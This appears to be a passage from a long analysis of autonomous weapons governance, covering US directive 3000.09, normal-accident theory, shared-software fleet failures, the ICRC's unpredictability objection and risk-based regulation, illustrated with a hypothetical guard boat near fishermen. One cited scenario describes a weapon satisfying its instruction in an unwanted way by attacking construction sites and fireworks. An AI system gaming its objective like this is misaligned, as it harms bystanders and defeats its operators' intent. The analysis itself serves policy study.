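| Weapons tight | Only aircraft that the crew has positively identified as hostile | Only vessels that the software labels as attack craft with high confidence |
| Weapons free | Any aircraft that the crew has not positively identified as friendly | Any vessel in the box that the software has not identified as friendly or civilian |

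An officer who orders "weapons tight" decides how much identification a crew needs before it fires, without choosing any particular aircraft. The officer also decides which mistake to risk, since "weapons free" makes a crew more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft and "weapons hold" makes a bomber more likely to get through. Defenders of the commander's role can argue that an autonomous weapon changes only who or what carries out the order.

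Suppose the boat has two settings for "tight". On the loose setting, the software mislabels 1 fishing boat in 1,000 and misses 1 attacker in 50. On the strict setting, it mislabels 1 in 10,000 but misses 1 attacker in 5. Over 500 watches, 10,000 fishing boats and perhaps ten attackers enter the box. If a supervisor stops nine in ten wrongful attacks, the loose setting leads to an average of one attack on fishermen and 0.2 missed attackers, and the strict setting to 0.1 attacks on fishermen and two missed attackers.

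Choosing between those settings is a proper job for a commander, but no commander can do it sensibly without the four error rates and an estimate of how many attackers will come. An air defence officer has usually worked with human crews for years and has some idea of how they interpret "tight". A crew may also hesitate over an aircraft that meets the criteria but is flying along an airline route, whereas the software only applies its setting.

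### Deveraux's four principles

The fullest recent statement of this view is *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), from the US Army War College. Deveraux argues that people have focused too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. In Deveraux's view, "a human is always in the loop", because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux therefore argues that the Pentagon should write down what a commander must do before launch, and treat a commander who has done it as having exercised enough judgement.

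Deveraux groups the requirements under four headings. One is certification, which here means certifying people. A designated organisation, such as the Army's centre for artillery training, would write the doctrine and run a course that mixes classroom work with simulated missions. Graduates would receive a formal skill qualification, which both the operators and the staff who plan an attack would need.

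"Authority" means who may order a launch. Deveraux would let it vary with the weapon and the place, as the US Army already does with long-range missiles and mines scattered from a distance. A division or a joint task force might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against keeping the decision at the highest level, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one.

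Under "restrictions", the Pentagon could forbid a few uses everywhere, such as attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. For other uses, planners would have to complete a checklist stating the area, the route, how long the weapon may go without human contact, and why the mission needs autonomy. Poor communications or a lack of air support might be good reasons.

Under the last heading, "accountability", units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements. A database like the one for aviation accidents would pass the lessons to designers, trainers and other users.

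Much of this would help at the anchorage, especially the requirement to say why the mission needs autonomy, which is also in the British proposal. The ban on targets that resemble civilian ones could even rule out the boat. Deveraux, who warned that a list of permitted, easily recognised targets would make the weapons less useful, would probably leave that decision to the commander.

The weakest part of Deveraux's argument is the proposal that the Pentagon define the loop so broadly that no weapon could ever be outside human control. People had designed the drone that capsized a towboat in California and decided where to use it, but nobody was controlling it while it circled back towards the captain. A definition that counts that drone as under control can't help a commander tell a well-controlled weapon from a badly controlled one. The claim about planning has a similar problem, because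 a certified staff can complete every item on a checklist using a description of the software that went out of date last week.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, is compatible with this view. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a commander's judgement in drawing the box could be enough.

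The directive doesn't define "appropriate", a word that Deveraux found nearly two dozen times in the short text. Flexible wording has some advantages, because a gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone that searches a town, but it also allows almost any arrangement to comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

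The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. A boat that chases an attacker to the edge of its permitted area would have to stop there or ask the supervisor. Deveraux points out that this requirement is a burden where communications are poor, which is also where commanders may want autonomy most.

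The testing clauses require realistic trials against an adaptive opponent and a search for unexpected behaviour. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. The US Department of Defense also provides for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state". On the boat, autonomous guard and remote control would be two such states, and changing how the boat switches between them might require a new trial of the whole system.

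These clauses call for "sufficient confidence" but set no maximum error rate. They make one senior official responsible for overseeing research into minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive also depends heavily on the Pentagon's director of operational testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

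### Whether the boat would need a senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they check, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check that trials have shown that commanders and operators can exercise judgement with the weapon's actual displays and training.

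Four kinds of use are exempt.

| Exempt use | Does it cover the boat? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | No, because the boat chooses its own targets |
| Supervised weapons that fire on materiel to protect crewed platforms or installations from sudden or massed attacks | Probably, while it guards the supply ships |
| Supervised weapons that fire on materiel to protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Probably, if it fires to protect itself or another uncrewed boat |
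| Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel | No, because the boat has a gun |

"Materiel" means military equipment, which normally includes vessels. The exemptions make sense for a gun that shoots down missiles, since a missile has nobody inside. A fast attack craft has a crew, but the wording doesn't restrict the exemption to uncrewed targets. A cautious official might still send the boat for review, but another could reasonably conclude that a weapon built to sink crewed vessels among fishing boats doesn't need review.

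The boat's exemption from the review depends on how the navy uses it. A commander who sends it to hunt along the coast needs specific approval first, because it is no longer defending anything nearby. The testing clauses apply whether or not a weapon is exempt.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The waiver doesn't cover the separate clauses on testing. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders have little idea how strict these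 rules are in practice.

### A directive under revision

The directive's current text dates from January 2023, and the Pentagon's priorities have changed since then. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo announced plans to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It also describes an October finding by congressional auditors that some Pentagon AI projects did not closely follow the department's own guidelines. The memo did not replace the directive, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 text as the latest version in March.

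On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

The presidential memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed, which could describe either a supervisor with a stop button or a commander who reads a report the next morning. It also makes commanders "responsible and accountable" for obligations about free speech, bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, but that passage doesn't mention people whom a weapon attacks by mistake.

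A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, about the risks of a rushed rewrite. Gallego feared that weaker reviews would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local people so that the host country would expel American forces, which depend on other countries for bases and overflight permission. A commander at one anchorage might judge the risk to nearby fishermen well without knowing that an alliance was also at risk.

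Congress may settle some of the wording. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the senior review into law and define what human judgement requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House version would extend the directive to software that helps plan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

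### Targeting doctrine and a new command

American targeting doctrine is moving towards the commander's view faster than the directive is. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not published it. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV published their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a person starts each action. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

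The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide any. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. Neither gives a commander much guidance on how to prepare for the change.

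On 30 September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

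The command may not get all the powers Hegseth wants. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law but may need legislation to give it the planned control over budgets and purchases. The Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower buying powers. In December, support in Congress looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

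Two officials running the project promised in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. The Pentagon will decide which ones to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat, and commanders in each region will choose their own mix. This should produce more realistic evidence than a contractor's demonstration, but it also means that commanders will sometimes use weapons to find out how well they work. Those commanders need to know which parts of the risk nobody has measured yet.

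### What the boat's commander must be told

A commander can own a risk only if someone has described it. An officer who signs for "the boat" without knowing how often it mistakes fishermen for attackers has accepted blame for a future accident without judging the risk. To accept the risk knowingly, the boat's commander would need at least the following.

| What the commander needs to know | Who should provide it | Why it matters at the anchorage |
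|---|---|---|
| How often the software mislabels fishing boats, and how many trials support the figure | Testers | 6,000 clean passes support a claim of 1 in 2,000, but not of 1 in 10,000 |
| How often it misses attackers | Testers | The supply ships' gunners have to stop the ones it misses |
| Where it performs badly, and what nobody has tested | Testers and engineers | Rain, spray or a local type of hull may raise the error rate |
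| How many wrongful attacks these supervisors are likely to stop | The unit's training staff, from trials with similar crews | Stopping half instead of nine in ten means five times as many wrongful attacks |
| Who uses the water, and when | Intelligence staff and, where possible, local harbour officials | The fishing fleet may move into the box next week |
| What has changed since the commander's training | Designers, through the maintainers who load the update | The boat may no longer abandon a vessel that turns away |
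| What it does when its radio or a sensor fails | Designers | The supervisor's stop order may not arrive |
| How an enemy could fool it | Intelligence staff and the team that attacked it in trials | An attacker may tow a fishing net |
| What has gone wrong on other boats | The office that keeps the incident records | Identical software will probably repeat the mistake |
| What the law requires in this use | The commander's legal adviser | A crew may surrender without leaving its craft |
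| What the alternatives would risk | The commander's own planners | A crewed launch also attacks fishermen by mistake |

Leaving out one row can make the others misleading. Suppose testers tell the commander that the software mislabels 1 fishing boat in 1,000, and the commander correctly calculates that this means one wrongful attack in 500 watches. The engineers know that the software mislabels 1 in 100 in heavy rain, but nobody tells the commander. During a rainy week, the expected number of wrongful attacks per watch is 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02, or one in 50 watches. The commander has accepted a tenth of the real risk, and might have moved the box or sent a crewed launch after learning the error rate in rain.

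American policy covers only part of the list. The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained. For commanders, it requires training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can and can't do, and the services must review these "periodically". A yearly review would be of little use for a boat that gets new software every month. The directive doesn't require anyone to give a commander an error rate for the waters in question. Deveraux's qualification for planning staff would help, because a trained planner would know to ask for one.

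The president's memorandum bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that American forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, some official will know about each important update to the boat. But that official might work in a procurement office thousands of kilometres from the anchorage, so somebody still has to tell the commander before the next watch. The Senate committee's proposed record of failures and near misses would also help if commanders could see the entries soon enough to act on them.

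Officers could object that war never offers this much information. Commanders send people into danger every day on the basis of old maps and bad reports, and one who waited for a complete table would lose the supply ships. This is a good reason not to demand certainty about facts that nobody has, such as where the enemy will attack tonight. But the navy already knows that the software is weak in rain and has failed to pass this on. The description can also include what nobody knows. A commander can quickly read that nobody has tested the boat in waves above two metres, and then decide whether the danger to the supply ships justifies trying it.

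The people who describe the risk may also have reasons to understate it, since a programme office wants its weapon in service and a supplier wants the next order. Suppliers do sometimes warn against a use. NDTV reports that Anthropic, which provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department because it insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A commander at sea has no practical way to check a risk figure, whether it is reassuring or alarming.

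Pressure to move quickly can also distort the choice. The Pentagon's recent memorandum on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is sound advice, because an unguarded ship is in danger too. The memorandum also requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, and tells officials to reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. If the navy applied those rules to the boat, officials could reuse results from a quiet anchorage when the boat moved to a busy one, and an officer who objected that the fishing traffic was different would have to explain why in writing.

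## The view that some autonomous weapons cannot be made safe enough

Some people think that a commander cannot weigh the risks of certain autonomous weapons because nobody can determine those risks, or that the worst outcome is too terrible to accept even if it seems unlikely. They give three reasons. Complicated systems that react quickly will sooner or later have accidents that nobody foresaw. A fault in shared software can make a whole fleet attack the wrong people before anyone intervenes. And if nobody can foresee what a weapon will do, nobody can show that any use of it is safe. These reasons often appear together, but they don't all apply to the same weapons.

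### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that operators can't see or don't expect. They are also tightly coupled, meaning their parts have no slack between them, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is wrong.

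*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a well-known example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and its indicator failed. Nobody had foreseen this combination of ordinary faults, which unfolded in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

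UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applies Perrow's theory to weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to belong to larger systems that are. It warns that backups can cause accidents as well as prevent them, because each one adds interactions and may encourage operators to take more risks.

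This could happen at the anchorage if two guard boats shared sensor data to check each other's labels. Spray on the first boat's camera makes a fishing vessel look like an attack craft, and the boat sends that label to the second. The second boat's software combines the label with its own blurred picture and returns the same label with higher confidence. The first boat's software treats the reply as independent confirmation and fires. Both boats have worked as designed, and the wrongful attack resulted from the cross-check that was meant to prevent it. An analyst using STPA might well find this loop, but Perrow's theory implies that a complicated enough system will contain others that nobody has found.

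Two drone boats collided during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, the other hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. A person with direct knowledge blamed the same mixture of software failures and human error as in the towing accident a few weeks earlier. The collision fits Perrow's description, though one collision in a test can't show that such accidents are unavoidable.

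Armed forces, unlike power companies, also have reasons to give up some safety. A commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, as UNIDIR points out, and then nobody can monitor the weapon or shut it down. A commander may also not want the weapon to be too predictable, because an enemy who can predict it can counter it.

The argument's weakness is that an accident can be inevitable and still be rare. An accident with a 1 in 10 chance each year and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance will both happen eventually, but the average wait is ten years for the first and 10,000 years for the second. Airliners are also complex, but their accidents are rare enough that most people sensibly continue to fly.

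Perrow's followers can reply that nobody knows the rate for a new system. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*. A navy's estimate for its guard boats could be as wrong as the managers' was.

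Perrow recommended comparing the damage that a system of this kind could do with the cost of an alternative, and abandoning the system only where the risk was too great. The case against an autonomous weapon therefore also depends on how much harm one accident could do.

### One fault in fifty boats

Scharre wrote the study at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how powerful the weapon is, what it targets, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people need to intervene.

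Scharre illustrates this with weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has already chosen. The Harpy can spend more than two and a half hours searching for a radar, but it destroys itself on its first target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. Even if all three used identical targeting software, a fault in it could therefore do the least damage in the HARM and the most in the drone.

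The harm also grows with the number of weapons that share the fault. Suppose an update makes the guard boats' software label any fishing boat that has a new kind of tall aerial as an attack craft. Three of the 20 fishing boats that cross each box in a six-hour watch have one, so each guard boat attacks a fishing crew once every two hours on average. The supervisors see a convincing label and don't object. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of guard boats, times 0.5 attacks an hour, times the hours until someone stops them.

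| Time from the update until someone stops the boats | One guard boat | Fifty guard boats |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50 |
| 6 hours | 3 | 150 |

Ammunition limits how many wrongful attacks a fault can cause. If each of fifty boats can attack only twice before it reloads, together they can make at most 100, however long the fault lasts.

The table does not account for one advantage of the fleet, which is that a fault would show up sooner in fifty boats than in one. The first wrongful attack would come after about two and a half minutes on average, compared with two hours for a single boat. If the navy recognised that attack as a mistake and stopped every boat 12 minutes later, a single boat would make an average of 1.1 wrongful attacks and the fleet would make six. But someone would have to recognise the mistake from a report of what looked like a successful attack,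 realise that the other boats had the same fault, and reach all of them.

A single failure can cut off a whole fleet. In August 2025 an outage of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service left two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off California for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-deadly" if it instead keeps choosing new targets after losing contact with its operators. Fifty fail-deadly guard boats with the faulty update would make about 25 wrongful attacks during an hour's outage, and no supervisor could send a stop order.

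Human crews are less likely than autonomous weapons to fail together. Scharre argues that thousands of people across a battlefield will almost never make exactly the same mistake in the same way. A false intelligence report can mislead many crews at once, but some of them will probably hesitate when they see nets and fish boxes on the target's deck.

However, shared software doesn't necessarily raise the average number of mistakes. Suppose each of fifty boats has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault this year. The expected number of faulty boats is 0.5, whether the faults are independent or one fault affects all the boats. But a shared fault makes it much more likely that many boats fail at once. If faults are independent, the chance that ten or more boats fail is less than one in a billion, whereas if one fault would affect every boat, there is a 1% chance that all fifty fail.

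Someone who counted only expected deaths would have no reason to care whether mistakes happened all at once or over years, so the argument depends on many mistakes at once being worse. They often are. One attack on a foreign fishing boat might lead to an apology and compensation, while fifty in an afternoon might look like the start of a war. An enemy also has much more reason to look for a flaw that affects every autonomous boat.

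Scharre concludes that the military need must be "quite high" to justify the risk, and that a person should approve each target wherever possible. His argument is not a case for banning all autonomous weapons.

Fleets of this kind are getting closer to reality. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a US Navy unit drove an explosive drone boat into a decommissioned ship during an exercise, a few days after American forces first used such a boat in combat, at Bandar Abbas in Iran. The article gives no indication that either boat chose its own target.

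### Weapons whose effects nobody can foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to unpredictable weapons even if they operate alone and rarely fail. In May 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents anyone from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal reasoning. The law of war already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. People who launch an autonomous weapon don't choose its exact target, so they have to judge in advance whether every strike it might make in its area while it is active would be lawful. That requires knowing what its sensors detect, what counts as a target and how it might go wrong. If they can't know this,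 the ICRC considers the launch "tantamount to blind firing".

A low error rate in trials wouldn't answer this objection, because if nobody understands what makes the weapon fail, there is no way to tell whether the conditions it will be used in are similar enough to those in the trials. On this view, the commander has no basis for judging the risk, even if the risk happens to be small.

The ICRC's main examples are weapons that use machine learning and some kinds of swarm, in which many machines coordinate and may together do things nobody programmed. It is most worried about software that keeps learning after launch, because the weapon that attacks may then differ from the one testers and lawyers examined. The guard boat's ship recogniser is also hard to explain, but it changes only when engineers install an update, so testers have some time to measure how well it works. A ban on everything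 that uses machine learning would treat these two cases alike, although the evidence about them is very different.

The ICRC doubts that a commander could direct a swarm whose behaviour people can describe only with probabilities. But gunners also use probabilities to describe where their shells will land. The stronger objection is that the probabilities for a swarm may depend on surroundings that nobody can list in advance.

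Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, go further and argue that even rigorous testing can't make such weapons reliably predictable, in part because people can't measure what they don't know to measure. Conditions also change during a war, for example when soldiers get new uniforms, and a model that isn't retrained becomes less accurate. Software can also satisfy its instructions in a way nobody wanted. In one of their scenarios, a weapon told to reduce the sound of gunfire in an area starts attacking construction sites and fireworks.

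Their evidence consists of scenarios, which show how a weapon might go wrong but not how often. The point about measurement is also too strong, because investigators could count a guard boat's mistakes on patrols with its gun locked, even if they had foreseen none of them. The count would cover only the waters and weather the boat had encountered.

### Organisations with good safety records

Defenders of dangerous technology point to organisations that use it with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. Their members worry constantly about failure, train hard and learn from near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this optimistic theory with Perrow's in a table that UNIDIR reproduces. These are some of the main disagreements.

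| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can safety come first? | Yes, organisations can make it their priority | No, it always competes with other aims |
| Do backups help? | Yes, they can make a reliable system from unreliable parts | They often cause accidents by adding complexity |
| Can people train for the worst? | Yes, through constant exercises and simulations | Not for events that nobody has imagined |
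| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error | Poorly, because people deny responsibility and report badly |

The best military evidence for the optimists comes from American submarines. The US Navy lost 16 to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. After losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it began SUBSAFE, a programme of strict standards for submarines' design, materials, construction and testing. Scharre quotes an admiral who told Congress in 2003 that the navy had lost only one submarine since then, and that it was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the earlier rate, the navy would have lost about 13. Submarines improved in other ways over those 40 years, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole decline, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that careful organisation achieves little.

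Scharre doubts that armed forces could repeat this with all autonomous weapons. Few military communities work like American submariners, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. UNIDIR adds that careful operators may make less difference when a weapon works mostly out of their sight. A submariner who notices a leak also has a strong reason to report it, because the whole crew may drown. The guard boat has no crew, and the people most likely to die from its mistakes are fishermen, who can't report a near miss to the navy's safety office.

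A navy could still borrow some of these habits. It could investigate every stop order as a near miss, and give a safety office outside the programme the power to ground the whole fleet. These measures would help most with faults that first show up in small ways. If a fault stays hidden until an enemy triggers it, even a careful organisation has no earlier incidents to learn from.

### Fewer boats, shorter missions, fewer shots

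Another reply is that failures will happen but can be kept small. The HARM is less dangerous than the Harpy largely because it has less time and space in which to find a wrong target. The navy could likewise require each guard boat to get new permission after every attack. Fifty boats with a shared fault could then make at most fifty wrongful attacks before someone had to review what they had done.

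It could also limit how many boats share a fault. If it installed each update on five boats and waited a week before updating the other 45, the faulty software in the example would cause an average of five wrongful attacks in two hours instead of fifty. But those 45 boats would spend that week without the new defence against the enemy's new tactics.

A stronger measure would make every boat hold fire after any one of them attacked, until a person had checked the result. Scharre compares human approval to the "circuit breakers" that pause trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Regulators strengthened these after 2010, when automated trading contributed to a crash of nearly 10% within minutes. But wars have no regulator who can halt everyone. An enemy who learned about the boats' rule could sacrifice one craft to stop all fifty guns from firing and then attack the supply ships.

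Some of these limits are old. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them, and the ICRC regards mines set off by their victims as simple autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants limits on every autonomous weapon it would not ban outright, including on area, duration and the number of attacks. It would allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The guard boat would meet the first condition, because an attack craft is a naval vessel, but however good its recogniser was, it would fail the second at this anchorage because fishermen work there.

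Tight limits work better against the danger of scale than against the other two dangers. They cap the harm from an undiscovered fault, but they don't help the commander predict whether the next vessel to cross the box will set off the weapon.

### Sorting weapons by their risk

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object that the ICRC's ban requires a line between predictable and unpredictable weapons, when predictability is a matter of degree. They also think regulators should consider unpredictability together with other risks. A very unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

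They adapt a method from research on climate change. Regulators would look at the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures could reduce the harm. At the anchorage, the hazard includes the gun and the recogniser's mistakes. The fishermen are exposed, and they are more vulnerable if they have no radio and can't afford to fish elsewhere. The measures include the stop order and the limits on the box.

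Regulators would then grade the weapon by the severity and likelihood of the harm it could cause. In the researchers' illustrative table, a "major" harm is a low risk if its likelihood is under 20%, a high risk from 20% to 60%, and an extreme risk above that. If the evidence for that likelihood is weak, regulators can treat the harm as more likely. This is a sensible way to deal with unpredictability, because ignorance about a weapon counts against it without automatically ruling it out.

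The table would need a lot of work before anyone used it for weapons. Under it, even a 19% chance of a major harm is a low risk. If a wrongful attack counts as a major harm, the guard boat's 1 in 500 chance of one per watch is a low risk, but the 63% chance over 500 watches is an extreme risk. The American matrix would at least grade the risk for a single watch as High. The researchers present their table as a starting point and acknowledge that critics have found faults in such tables.

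The last step is to decide how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula from legal theory:

W = (interference × value of the principle) ÷ (importance of the military interest × value of that interest)

The higher W is, the less risk people should tolerate. Suppose regulators value protecting civilians and defending the supply ships equally. If they score how much the boat interferes with protecting civilians as 4 and the importance of guarding these ships as 2, W is 2, which favours protecting the fishermen. If the ships carry the only fuel for a fleet and the importance of guarding them rises to 4, W falls to 1. These scores are invented, and the researchers suggest none because people could see them as arbitrary.

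The method would place each weapon in one of three classes: broadly acceptable, acceptable under some conditions, or completely unacceptable. Regulation could then range from voluntary codes of conduct to a ban. The same weapon could move between classes, because the method assesses a particular design in a particular setting. A guard boat might be broadly acceptable in an empty stretch of sea, acceptable near a fishing ground with a supervisor and tight limits on where it can operate, and unacceptable in a crowded harbour.

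This is more flexible than a ban on unpredictable weapons, but it has a legal difficulty. The law of war lets commanders weigh accidental harm to civilians against military advantage, but it forbids them to aim at civilians, however large the advantage. A formula that weighs the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters against a military interest could blur the difference between these two rules, although the researchers say no principle should disappear entirely.

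The method also needs an estimate of likelihood, and Perrow's followers think nobody can supply one for a complicated new system. Raising the grade when knowledge is weak helps with uncertainties that people recognise, but less with interactions that nobody has thought of. Somebody also has to choose the scores. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but they admit that it is hard to define the worldwide community whose tolerance for risk should count.

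### Which weapons the arguments apply to

The table shows roughly how strongly each argument applies to five weapons.

| Weapon | Unforeseen accidents | One fault in many units | Unpredictable effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defence, with its operators on board | Moderately, because it is complicated and fast | Weakly, because the crew can switch it off | Weakly, if it follows fixed rules |
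| Harpy | Weakly, because it is fairly simple | Moderately, because each hits one target but may be impossible to recall | Moderately, because nobody knows who will be near the radar |
| One guard boat | Moderately | Weakly | Depends on trials in similar waters |
| Fifty networked guard boats | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly, if they coordinate in untested ways |
| A weapon that keeps learning after launch | Strongly | Strongly, if units share what they learn | Strongly |

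Perrow's comparison of harm with alternatives probably favours keeping missile defence systems. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval. These systems protect ships, bases and vehicles with people in them, and their operators can physically disable them. They can still have terrible accidents, as the Patriot system did when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But without them, a navy may lose a ship and its crew to missiles that arrive too fast for people to approve each shot.

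None of the three arguments applies to a simple weapon that attacks people, such as a single gun, connected to nothing else, that shoots anyone who crosses a marked line. It has few parts to interact, it shares no software with other guns, and everybody knows what it will do. But it would also shoot a soldier who crosses the line to surrender. The ICRC proposes a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a person can surrender or be wounded between activation and attack, and because it considers such weapons ethically unacceptable. Scharre sees little military need for them, since attackers on foot usually move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot.

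The timing of a ban matters too. The ICRC observes that some of the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had used the weapons. It is too late to ban the Harpy that early, because armies have owned it for decades. States would find it easier to give up weapons that keep learning after launch before their armed forces come to depend on them.

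## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Everyone who would field the guard boat counts on people to stop some of its mistakes. The supervisor in the earlier examples stops nine wrongful attacks in ten, but that figure is an assumption. Accident inquiries, experiments and recent wars give some idea of a realistic figure, but their findings conflict.

### Two kinds of shootdown

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's Aegis combat system was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) links the shootdown to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

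Several earlier decisions affected the last few minutes, including the designers' choice to leave the rate of climb off the display. Regan's essay for the Lieber Institute describes how the crew was watching other possible threats while the ship fought small armed Iranian speedboats. The crew feared that an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming to attack them. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that some of them had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain relied on their reports and authorised two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The airliner might have been saved if the display had been better or if the captain had not already been in a gunfight, but no inquiry can show which change would have been enough.

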